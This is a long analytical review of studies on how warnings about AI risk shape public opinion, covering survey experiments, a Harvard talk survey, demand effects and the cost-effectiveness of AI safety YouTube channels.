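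The extinction headlines mostly did not distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the February experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points out of five. The rise was smaller in June and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The only sign of distraction came in May, in an experiment with 3,000 British and American participants. The headlines lowered ratings of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, a fall that narrowly missed significance after correction. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test in June with more people, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could be chance. The published figures imply that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

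This is good evidence that five headlines about extinction do not make individual readers care less about present harms. Whatever they had read, participants still thought immediate harms much more likely than existential ones. But a rating scale lets people rate every risk highly, while newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Asking each participant to divide $100 between research on extinction and research on bias would have been a harder test. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes put the conclusion more cautiously than the article's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of attention to present problems.

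Distraction could also happen inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual readers, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

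In one version of the complaint, critics say that talk of extinction makes AI seem powerful and so attracts investment, which draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the claims this argument depends on: that investment rose, that talk of extinction caused the rise, and that the extra investment led people to neglect present harms. The second claim may be the weakest, since ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry. A survey experiment cannot settle whether the argument holds. Researchers would have to examine grants, parliamentary hearings and regulators' budgets, and estimate what would have happened if nobody had talked about extinction.

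### Wording, pictures and counterarguments

Critics of AI coverage often object to language that treats AI as a person, such as "thinks" or "hallucinates", because they fear it makes readers overestimate what AI can do. The main experiment by Hou and colleagues tested this on 718 people. Each read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either chatbots or the recommendation systems that suggest products and videos. Half the versions used human-like language and half did not. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them.

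The wording made little difference. On 12 of 13 measures, including loss of control and the effect on society, the evidence favoured no effect, and on the remaining one it was inconclusive. The study could have missed an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, and it did not test the effect of reading such language for years. Still, campaigners probably have better uses for their time than debating whether to write that an AI "wants" something.

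Pictures may not matter much either. An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, paired short texts with images of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films, or with no image. People who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported it more than people who read one presenting it as Pandora's box, but the images did not affect opinion. However, showing a still image beside a survey question is a weak test of how a film might affect people.

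Whether readers also see the other side does seem to matter. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven arguments and gave a new estimate.

In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. If people who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 80 polls. Many of those who lowered their estimate had called the argument fairly compelling. The main poll, of 500 people, left out the counterarguments, and 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the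 same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

The comparison between the polls is only suggestive, because respondents were not randomly assigned to see the counterarguments. If the pattern is real, experiments that show people a warning by itself overstate how much it will achieve in public, where opponents will answer it. One reader proposed following each counterargument with a reply. That would be a useful experiment, because campaigners can prepare such replies.

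AI Impacts also included a control argument, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although only two others did less to raise estimates of the danger. Many participants evidently gave polite or careless ratings. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. The answer format also affected estimates, which were much lower among people who chose from ranges on buttons.

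The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners rely on constantly, did worst at raising estimates. Its claim was that experts put a substantial probability on extinction, with 5% given as an example. Participants' own average was already 24%, so one reader suggested that they had moved towards the lower number. There were only about 45 people per argument, so the ranking may also be mostly luck. The 2023 extinction statement gave no number, and these polls don't show that its approach failed.

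### Fear and the promise of a remedy

Because people can believe that AI is dangerous and still see no point in regulating it, Johanna also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support relative to the control group. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not significant.

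The hopeful article seems to have done well because its readers found it more credible and were more likely to think regulation would work. But readers who felt more afraid also supported regulation more. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause the most, and readers who felt hopeful were less likely to want one. A campaign for new safety rules might therefore do best to explain the danger and then show how the rules would reduce it, while too much reassurance could reduce support for a campaign to halt development.

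The evidence for this advice is weaker than the evidence that the articles worked. People were randomly assigned an article to read, but how frightened they became and whether they thought regulation would work were not randomised. People who already liked regulation would probably both support it and expect it to work. Each type of appeal was also tested with only one article, so a reader of the results asked whether some other difference between the articles could explain them. Johanna asks people to treat the findings with caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

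A better experiment would assign people to read about the danger, the remedy, both or neither. To detect whether the remedy's effect is a tenth of a standard deviation larger when people also read about the danger, each of the four groups would need about 3,140 people, or 12,500 in all. That is expensive for a charity, but a large funder could afford it.

Another tactic, making the danger seem closer, has done poorly. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024 they told some of 2,440 American adults that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. Taken together, the forecasts slightly increased worry about unemployment but did not change support for a universal basic income, retraining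 or limits on automation.

When Menon and Zhang looked at each date separately, only the most distant, 2060, raised worry significantly. They suggest that people found it more believable than a date two years away. This fits Johanna's study, where the most frightening article was also the least credible. But Menon and Zhang did not measure credibility, and people may accept a date without feeling any need for a new policy.

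### When the outcome is a petition

Most experiments measure only what people say they think. In late 2024 Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, also gave 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy a chance to sign a petition. Each person first read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none. One statement predicted growth and new jobs. Another predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The third said that the future was uncertain and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. Those who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, so they were more likely to take in the message than people who see an advert.

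The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% in the control group, and the share who gave job losses as a reason by 12.1 points. It had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition, while the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness by about 3 and 3.5 points respectively. The subtitle's claim that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people is therefore true of those two statements, but not of the pessimistic one, which warned about jobs.

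This matters for the advice to open with jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues used a MaxDiff test to ask which message would make people most likely to act. Jobs did best and existential risk did worst. Battiston and colleagues tested this more directly, though with a different statement and different people, and found that a warning about jobs changed opinion without producing more action. None of the statements mentioned extinction, so the result does not show that extinction would have done better. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development in their February experiment, but the main text of their article does not report a result for it.

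Most participants who said they would sign a petition did not. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% then signed on Change.org. The survey company allowed the link to appear only at the end of the questionnaire, which probably reduced the number of signatures. The researchers also could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the randomised result covers only intentions to sign.

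Oddly, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education policies. Perhaps any reminder that politicians might deal with AI makes people want them to act. This result shows the value of giving the control group a neutral text, because researchers who compared only the pessimistic statement with no text would have credited the rise to the warning.

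Researchers have begun to measure other kinds of behaviour. The plan for *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment with 1,500 people that began in June 2026, includes showing them different videos and recording whether they choose to take up training in new skills. This could show whether a warning leads people to protect their own position instead of seeking a political solution, as many participants in Seismic's focus groups did.

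### An attempt to persuade experts

Warnings have more influence if experts support them, so it helps to know what persuades experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. Each rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings. The AI researcher Stuart Russell explained the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned about several technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, described a dramatic near future. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction.

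Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not enough to rule out chance, and the effects of the four texts did not differ significantly. Participants found Russell's the most convincing. Some explained what had put them off, and one complained that the text extended a line on a graph as if trends always continue.

Field takes the small changes as a sign that experts have settled worldviews and may be defensive about them. The study is too small to show this. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, and with groups that small only a very large effect would show up reliably. The sample may also be unusual, because only about one in ten of the people Field emailed took part.

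Field also found that experts who knew the ideas of AI safety were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than people, 15% thought we could always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity. But worried people also read more about the subject, and having people read a single short text does not test whether months of study would change a sceptic's mind.

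The table shows the smallest effect each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting, calculated by rearranging the sample-size formula. Group sizes marked "about" assume that researchers divided participants evenly between groups.

| Experiment | Comparison | People per group | Smallest effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | Pessimistic statement or none | 2,650 and 3,304 | 0.07 |
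| Hoes and Gilardi, June 2024 | Extinction headlines or none | About 1,200 | 0.11 |
| UC Merced | One arrival date or none | About 610 | 0.16 |
| Hou and colleagues | Human-like or plain wording | 366 and 352 | 0.21 |
| Johanna | One article or none | About 300 | 0.23 |
| AI Impacts, main poll | One argument or the music argument | About 45 | 0.59 |
| Field | One warning or the news article | About 22 | 0.84 |

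Hou and colleagues, AI Impacts and Field also asked for people's views beforehand, so their studies could detect somewhat smaller effects than the table shows. Even so, a result of "no difference" is informative in the top rows but means very little in the bottom two, so the lack of an effect on petitions deserves more weight than the lack of an effect on experts.

### How fast the effects fade

Almost all these experiments measured opinion within minutes of the message. The exception was Battiston and colleagues, who questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for political intervention or support for any specific policy. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed, which may have made people forget a short statement about AI.

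The follow-up could easily have missed an effect smaller than the original. If the participants were evenly divided, each group had about 750 people, enough to detect a difference of about seven points, which is as large as the original effect of the pessimistic statement. If 40% of that effect (2.7 points) had persisted, a follow-up of this size would have missed it about four times in five.

Larger studies of political persuasion give a better idea of how the effects of persuasion fade, though none of them concerns warnings about AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults spent an average of nine minutes discussing political issues with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. The conversations were initially 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same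 models, but this does not show that the effects of written messages fade faster.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed people for longer. Five to ten months after a conversation, the effect of AI persuaders had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of skilled human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4. In a separate test, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, researchers detected no effect of either on a new decision about donating.

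Persuasion therefore seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If effects shrank by the same proportion every month, an effect that fell to 39% of its original size after one month would be below 1% after five. About 14% of the AI persuaders' effect lasted at least that long. The two studies used different AI models and subjects, so this comparison is only a rough guide to how persuasion fades.

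The timing of a message may matter as much as its content. A film that shifts opinion by five points in the week before a parliamentary vote could help a campaign more than one that shifts it by ten points a year earlier. Repeating a message may also help, but participants in these experiments did not see the same warning week after week, as they would in a real campaign.

Measuring a message's lasting effect takes a much larger study than measuring its immediate effect. Suppose a film about AI moves opinion by a quarter of a standard deviation, and 40% of that effect remains after a month. The lasting effect is a tenth of a standard deviation, so the follow-up needs about 1,570 people in each group. If only 26% of participants come back, as in the study by Battiston and colleagues, the researchers have to start with about 6,000 people who see the film and 6,000 who do not.

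## Before-and-after studies of talks, articles and videos

Few organisations can recruit 12,000 people to test one film. A much cheaper way to evaluate a message is to ask an audience the same questions before and after it, then subtract:

change = average answer after − average answer before

Before-and-after studies suit real events because the organisers need only a short questionnaire and do not have to turn anyone away to form a comparison group. They also need far fewer people than randomised experiments, since each person's second answer is compared with their own first answer. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, about 470 people are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a change of a tenth of a standard deviation. A randomised experiment that also questions people beforehand needs about 1,600.

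The change may partly reflect other news or a demand effect, and the calculation leaves out people who went home without answering again. Even if the change is real among people who chose to come, people who would never have come might react differently.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

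*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of the event's audience. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers calculated averages from the midpoints. The survey was answered by 129 people before the event and 113 after it, including 89 who answered both times.

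Among those 89, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer twice. The paper's abstract gives the median instead, which rose from 50% to 70%. The median makes the change look much larger because, when calculated from ranges, it can only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another.

People also became slightly more confident in their estimates. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. The share who agreed at all was already 93%, which left little room to grow, and it rose to 96%.

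The change depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

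The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, too few to count as a trend. The pattern among the others is clearer, and it makes sense that newcomers would learn more from an introductory talk. But the survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event, so people whose views had just changed a lot might have concluded that they had known little beforehand. That would create some of this pattern.

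The audience was also unusual. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave an average estimate of 16.2% and a median of 5% on a similar question that did not ask them to assume companies would be unimpeded. Four in five of the 89 respondents from the audience had already heard at least a moderate amount about the arguments. Only 16 newcomers, who may be the people a campaign most wants to reach, answered the surveys before and after the event.

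The two people on stage wrote the paper, and one of them was promoting the book. They disclose this and discuss most of the study's weaknesses, but they also put the most striking figure in the abstract, which an outside analyst would have had less reason to do.

### What the missing answers could change

Forty people answered the survey before the event but not after it. Some may have been in a hurry or overlooked the second link. Others may have disliked what they heard, in which case the results from the 89 who answered twice make the talk look more persuasive than it was. The table shows how the average for all 129 depends on the 40 missing answers.

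| Assumed change among the 40 | Average change among all 129 |
|---|---|
| Rise of 6.4 points, like the others | +6.4 |
| No change | +4.4 |
| Fall of 5 points | +2.9 |
| Fall of 14.2 points | 0 |

A fall of 14 points seems unlikely, given that only six of the other 89 people lowered their estimate, so missing answers probably don't account for the whole rise, though they could easily account for a third of it. The result is less secure for the whole audience of about 180, because roughly 90 of them did not answer both surveys. If those people's estimates had fallen by an average of just over six points, the average for the whole audience would not have changed.

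Organisers can learn something about the people who skipped the second survey from their answers to the first. If these 40 people began with much lower estimates than the 89 who answered both surveys, sceptics were probably more likely to leave or lose interest.

### What a comparison group would have added

Harvard could have created a comparison group by holding the event on two evenings and randomly assigning people to one of them. During the first evening, those assigned to the second would have taken the same survey twice at home, an hour apart. If their average had risen by one point, perhaps because the first survey made them think about the subject, the event would have added 5.4 points rather than 6.4. Other news is unlikely to change the answers much within an hour.

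A comparison with people waiting at home could not remove a demand effect, because those people would not have had Soares in front of them. A group that heard an equally forceful speaker argue that the danger is exaggerated would have been more informative. If each audience had moved towards its speaker's view, the organisers would have learned that an hour with a confident speaker shifts answers in either direction.

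In the Field survey of AI experts, concern rose slightly after the warnings, but readers of an ordinary news article responded in much the same way. Without that comparison, a campaigner could have taken the rise as a small success for the warnings.

Even without a comparison group, a third survey between the talk and the conversation would have shown whether Kestin's counterarguments reversed some of the effect of Soares's talk. In the small AI Impacts poll that listed counterarguments without replies, most people who changed their estimate lowered it. At Harvard, Soares could reply and estimates rose, but nobody can tell whether his replies explain the different result.

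### How serious demand effects are

The idea of demand effects comes from laboratory psychology. In 1962 Martin Orne argued that people in experiments try to be good subjects. They use the instructions, the materials and the researcher's manner to work out what the researcher expects, and then behave accordingly.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether people in online studies change their answers to match what the researchers want. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them, chosen at random, what the researchers hoped to find. This did not change the results. Even offering people money to give the expected answer had no consistent effect. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) describes similar tests on 2,254 people, who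 understood the hypothesis but did not change their responses to fit it. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the likely impact is limited and that good study design normally deals with it.

These findings are reassuring about the randomised experiments on AI headlines and articles, nearly all of which took place online, but much less so about talks. Mummolo and Peterson explain that participants in an online experiment usually see only one version of the material, so they have to guess what the researcher is comparing, and no researcher is present to give hints. At Harvard, the book's title stated the conclusion, its co-author was in the room, and the audience was asked the same question twice within about an hour.

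Inattention may also explain the online results. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren’t paying attention* (2019) discusses them alongside work by Sood, which suggests that many online participants are too inattentive to notice what a researcher wants. People who attend an evening lecture are presumably paying attention, so they may be more likely to notice.

As Kestin and Soares point out, anonymity reduced the pressure to be polite, because nobody could see who had disagreed with the speaker. They also argue that people really changed their minds, since those who raised their estimates tended to become more confident too. This is weak evidence, because the correlation was only 0.29 and a person who wanted to be encouraging might well have raised both answers. The data fit a general upward shift about 3,700 times better than an even split between rises and falls. This makes luck a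 very poor explanation, but politeness would produce the same shift.

### Asking people whether they have changed

Some evaluators skip the first survey and ask people only afterwards whether the message affected them. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, did this in a pilot with 100 Americans. Twenty were friends and family, and the other 80 were recruited through Prolific for $125.71. Each person read one of four randomly chosen short texts: a summary of expert opinion, an explanation of how AI can pursue goals too literally, an analogy about a child hiring an adult to run a company, or a story in which people gradually lose control of AI.

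Afterwards, 27% said they were slightly more concerned about catastrophic risks, 31% moderately more and 21% much more, which together make up the 79% that Wilson reports. Only 2% were less concerned. The story scored highest, but the differences between the texts were small enough to be due to chance. Wilson also cites an effect size of 0.228 as evidence that the reading had a moderate impact. That statistic measures how much the four texts differed from each other, so it would be zero if all four had raised concern by the same large amount.

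The answer options favoured a positive result, because three of the five were degrees of "more concerned" and only one was "less concerned". A bigger problem is that people are bad at reporting how their views have changed. Graham and Coppock (2020), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, give the example of a 2017 poll about Roy Moore, a Senate candidate in Alabama whom several women had accused of sexual misconduct. 29% of voters said the allegations made them more likely to support him, but most of them probably meant that they supported him anyway. Similarly, someone who has worried about AI for years may tick "much more concerned" to show how worried they are.

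Graham and Coppock compared people's own reports of how information changed their views with randomised experiments on the same information. In 12 of 20 comparisons, people reported a change in the opposite direction to the one the experiment found. For example, when given a list of what was in a 2017 tax law, most Democrats said it made them less supportive of the law and most Republicans said it made them more supportive, but the experiment found little effect on either group.

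People reported changes in their views more accurately when researchers asked for their present view and then what they would have said without the information. That method got the direction of change wrong in only three of the 20 comparisons. It also produces smaller changes. SurveyMonkey's *How to Ask About Attitude Change* compared the two methods on worry about a new COVID variant. When asked directly, 39% said they were more concerned, but the alternative method put the figure at only 17%. Wilson's 79% could also be lower with this method, though nobody can say by how much.

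Measuring people's views both before and after they see a message avoids relying on their memory of what they used to think. Hou and colleagues did this with the 97 people who read about severe risks, and it would have added little to Wilson's costs.

### Articles and videos in 2022 and 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to inform the public about threats to humanity, published one of the earliest studies of this kind in March 2023. It showed articles and videos about extinction from AI to 500 American and Dutch adults, in ten surveys of 50 people each. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. That rise of 6.8 points is close to the one at Harvard, although these people's initial estimates were much lower and they had not chosen to attend a talk on the subject.

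The Observatory also asked people to rank the events most likely to cause human extinction, and counted anyone who mentioned AI for the first time or moved it up the list as having become more aware. The share averaged 40%, and ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the talk, article or video. But the Observatory grouped people who moved AI down the list with those who did not change. Suppose a video has no effect, but people answer a little carelessly, so 20% move AI up and 20% move it down. The Observatory would count a fifth of viewers as having become more aware. Averaging people's estimates avoids this flaw because rises and falls cancel out.

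The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans in April 2023. Its *AI X-Risk in the News* suggests that items from trusted outlets worked better. Yet two articles from Time raised the average estimate by different amounts, about 11 points and 4 points. The gap could reflect the content or the author, or it could be due to chance, since each article had only 50 readers.

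The answers people gave before they saw anything were more useful. In December 2022, 6.9% named AI as a possible cause of extinction without prompting. Four months later, after ChatGPT had become famous, 12.3% did. The earlier group included Dutch people, which may explain part of the difference, but a charity that surveyed the public on these two dates could easily have credited its own campaign with the rise.

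### Workshops and films

Recent evaluations of AI workshops mostly concern general knowledge of AI. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) studied one-day workshops at three Australian state schools. Students filled in paper forms, 205 of them before the workshops and 163 afterwards. The forms were anonymous, so the researchers could not match each student's answers from before and after.

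Students reported knowing much more about AI, and the share who recognised that Netflix uses it rose from 38% to 66%. Even if none of the 42 missing students had recognised this, the share would still have been 52%. The form also listed a microwave and a calculator, and the share who thought these used AI hardly changed. This suggests that students had learned something specific and were not just ticking every box to please the staff.

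After the workshops, participants showed no clear change in whether they expected AI to be good for society. Their worry about jobs changed only slightly, and that could be chance given how many questions the researchers tested. A lesson can evidently teach people about AI without changing how concerned they are about it. But these workshops covered bias, privacy and faked videos, so they are weak evidence of what a lesson on extinction would do.

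In April 2025 the AI Safety Awareness Project's *AI Safety Workshop Series* (2025) offered free 90-minute workshops in several cities, with a short talk, live demonstrations and exercises in forecasting AI's future. No evaluation of the workshops appears to have been published.

Film screenings are another missed opportunity for before-and-after studies. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) describes a campus screening after which a panel of academics criticised the film for amplifying hype. A single survey at the end would mix the effects of the film and the panel. Surveying the audience before the film, after it and again after the panel would separate the two effects.

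### Small changes that would make these studies informative

Several improvements take little effort. Organisers can ask people to write the same private code on both forms, such as the last three digits of their phone number and the first letter of their street, so that the answers can be matched but stay anonymous. They can ask beforehand what people already know about the subject, and publish the first answers of people who did not fill in the second form. They can also ask about a danger the speaker never mentions, such as an asteroid strike, which would serve the same purpose as the microwave in the Australian study. If worry about asteroids rises as much as worry about AI, the event probably made people more anxious in general or more eager to give the answers they thought the organisers wanted.

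A follow-up a month later would show how much of the change lasts. Ideally, it would come from a university rather than the speaker's organisation, so that people feel less need to be polite. But other news can also change people's views within a month, so a follow-up is far more useful with a comparison group.

The cheapest way to get a comparison group is to use a waiting list. When more people sign up than there are seats, the organisers can draw lots for the early places, survey everyone at the same times, and let those who lose the draw attend later. Schools can draw lots for which classes have the workshop first, but they need many classes because students who share a teacher tend to answer alike.

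Organisers who do this should still survey people beforehand. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested whether asking the same question twice distorts an experiment. Across six experiments and 13,163 people, repeating the question made effects look slightly smaller, but the gain in precision usually outweighed this.

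For an event like the one at Harvard, adding a survey beforehand could determine whether a proper experiment is feasible. Suppose estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of 28 points, and people's first and second answers correlate at 0.8. Detecting a 6.4-point effect would then take about 300 people in each group with only a survey afterwards, but about 110 with surveys both before and after. The smaller experiment would still need about 220 people in total, 40 more than attended Soares's talk.

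## Counting reach and cost: the case of online video

A survey at a public talk covers a hundred or so people, but a successful video reaches millions whom its makers never meet. Funders who pay video makers therefore rely on the view counts and watch times that YouTube and TikTok record automatically.

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen used such records to publish a ranking of channels in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* They wanted to do for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health, which is to compare charities by how much good each dollar does and publish the analysis. They have an interest in the result because both help direct money on Manifund, a website through which donors fund projects, and some of that money goes to AI safety videos. Chen introduced the ranking in Manifund's newsletter.

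### The formula

The basic unit is the viewer-minute, which three weights then adjust for quality:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment / cost

- Views and length come from YouTube's public data.
- Share watched is how much of a video the average viewer sees. Abramovitch used creators' own figures if they sent them, and otherwise assumed 33%.
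- Audience quality is how much it matters that these particular people are watching. A person picked at random from the whole world scores 1, and most audiences score between 1 and 10.
- Fidelity is how well a video gets its message across, and how important that message is. The average video by Robert Miles, one of the first people to make YouTube videos about AI safety, scores 1. If a funder would swap four minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, the other video scores 0.25.
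- Alignment is how closely the message matches what the funder wants people to hear, from −1 for the exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match.
- Cost is the money spent plus the value of unpaid time, minus income from adverts and sponsors.

Abramovitch chose the three weights himself, after watching many of the videos and discussing them with Chen and others. Nobody tested what viewers had understood. He and Chen published their spreadsheet so that readers could put in their own weights, and readers are bound to differ on alignment. The formula allows a funder who wants videos to open with lost jobs to give a film about extinction an alignment weight of 0.3, and one who wants them to open with extinction to give it 1.

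Some of the choices have little effect on how the channels rank. For example, one reader proposed using Anthropic's videos as the standard for fidelity instead of Miles's. That would multiply every channel's score by the same number, so the order would stay the same, but it would change any comparison with spending outside the list, such as television advertising.

### What a dollar bought

Abramovitch estimated that Miles's channel cost $1 million ($100,000 a year for ten years) and drew 31.6 million viewer-minutes, or about 32 viewer-minutes per dollar. A reader, Michael Dickens, recalculated the results for ten channels as views per dollar and published scores that combine views with viewer-minutes. The numbers in the last column of the table are approximate because they are worked back from those scores and the figure for Miles.

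| Channel | Cost counted | Views per dollar | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Context (80,000 Hours) | $126,000 | 36 | 340 |
| AI Species (Drew Spartz) | $200,000 | 35 | 330 |
| Cognitive Revolution, a podcast | $750,000, less $500,000 of income | 23 | 230 |
| Future of Life Institute | $500,000 | 35 | 160 |
| Robert Miles | $1 million | 7 | 32 |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | 5 | 28 |
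| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | $24,000 | 217 | 18 |

For comparison, Abramovitch and Chen estimate that a dollar spent on either YouTube or Super Bowl adverts buys about 8 viewer-minutes. A dollar spent paying people the average world income to watch would buy 10. The best channels did more than 30 times better than that. Mox, a San Francisco workspace, later used a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to promote a three-month fellowship for 20 video makers.

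Several of the inputs were wrong or open to argument. The row for the Future of Life Institute counts 17 million views of its whole channel. Trazzi found that the institute's podcast had only about a million of these, and that some 12 million came from three films about killer robots and nuclear war. If the $500,000 paid only for the podcast, the institute's views per dollar fall from 35 to 2. Trazzi also showed that the viewer-minutes for the TikTok clips were too low by a factor of ten. With the corrected figure, the clips get about 160 viewer-minutes per dollar and move from the bottom of the table to the middle.

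Miles objected too. His channel had 46 million viewer-minutes, and he estimated another 97 million for videos he had made for Computerphile, a larger channel. He put his total funding at about $300,000, though he got that number from an AI research tool. By his figures, a dollar bought about 480 viewer-minutes, 15 times the published result. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time. Without a fixed rule for pricing unpaid time, the estimated cost of videos by a creator who lives on savings can vary widely.

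Subtracting income from costs distorts the scores of podcasts that earn back most of what they spend. Cognitive Revolution earned back two-thirds of its costs, which tripled its score. A podcast that earned back 99% would score a hundred times higher than it would based on spending alone, and one that broke even would have an infinite score. Abramovitch admits that this "somewhat breaks" the formula. A donor deciding whether to support such a podcast needs to know what it would do with extra money, since it may be able to continue without it.

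### How the weights change the order

Miles gained most from the quality adjustment. His weights multiply to 12, which raises his score from 32 viewer-minutes per dollar to about 380, more than any channel in the table scored before adjustment. Cognitive Revolution's weights multiply to 2.4, which raises its score to about 550. Trazzi's TikTok clips got a weight of 0.1, which left them with about 2, or 16 after the correction. Rational Animations ranked eighth both before and after the adjustment. Abramovitch and Chen say that good channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, but at least two channels score well above that range under their weights.

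Miles's high score rests on an informal survey. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety video makers they watched, and essentially all of them named Miles first. Three people said they worked in AI safety because of him. These answers are better evidence of influence than a view count, but four of the 50 worked in AI safety, and Abramovitch met the rest at Mox and at a regular social evening. Trazzi pointed out that for years almost nobody else made videos on the subject, so people who joined the field early would name Miles regardless of the quality of his current audience. If Miles's audience scored 4, as Rational Animations' did, instead of 12, his total would drop from 380 to about 125.

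Trazzi then rescored *The Inside View*, the channel where Trazzi publishes long interviews, raising it from Abramovitch's 0.2 to 2.7. One of the channel's most watched videos is an interview with Miles, and Cognitive Revolution had republished another of its interviews, so Abramovitch's score, a twelfth of Cognitive Revolution's, is hard to defend. But creators are not neutral judges of their own work. Trazzi first gave the TikTok clips 2.0, but halved that a day later, after the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda questioned whether people scrolling through TikTok take in much of what they see.

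Multiplying the three weights compounds their errors. If each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of eight. Before any adjustment, the best channel in the table beat the worst by a factor of 19, so the weights can overturn most of the ranking. A reader who does not share Abramovitch's judgement learns more from the unadjusted figures.

### A worked example

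One reader asked how the formula would treat *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence that Suzy Shepherd wrote and directed. It had 507,000 views and had won a $20,000 prize in a Future of Life Institute contest. If the average viewer watched a third of it, the film earned

507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes

Taking the prize as the cost gives 228 per dollar, about level with Cognitive Revolution, but the prize is not what the film cost to make. Trazzi believed Shepherd had spent less than $20,000 and perhaps less than $10,000, while counting the unpaid work of a writer, director and crew could easily bring the true cost to $60,000. The share of the film that viewers watched is also a guess. Trazzi's most popular podcasts averaged 12%, and a gripping short film might hold people for half its length.

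| Share watched | Cost of $10,000 | Cost of $20,000 | Cost of $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 164 | 82 | 27 |
| One third | 456 | 228 | 76 |
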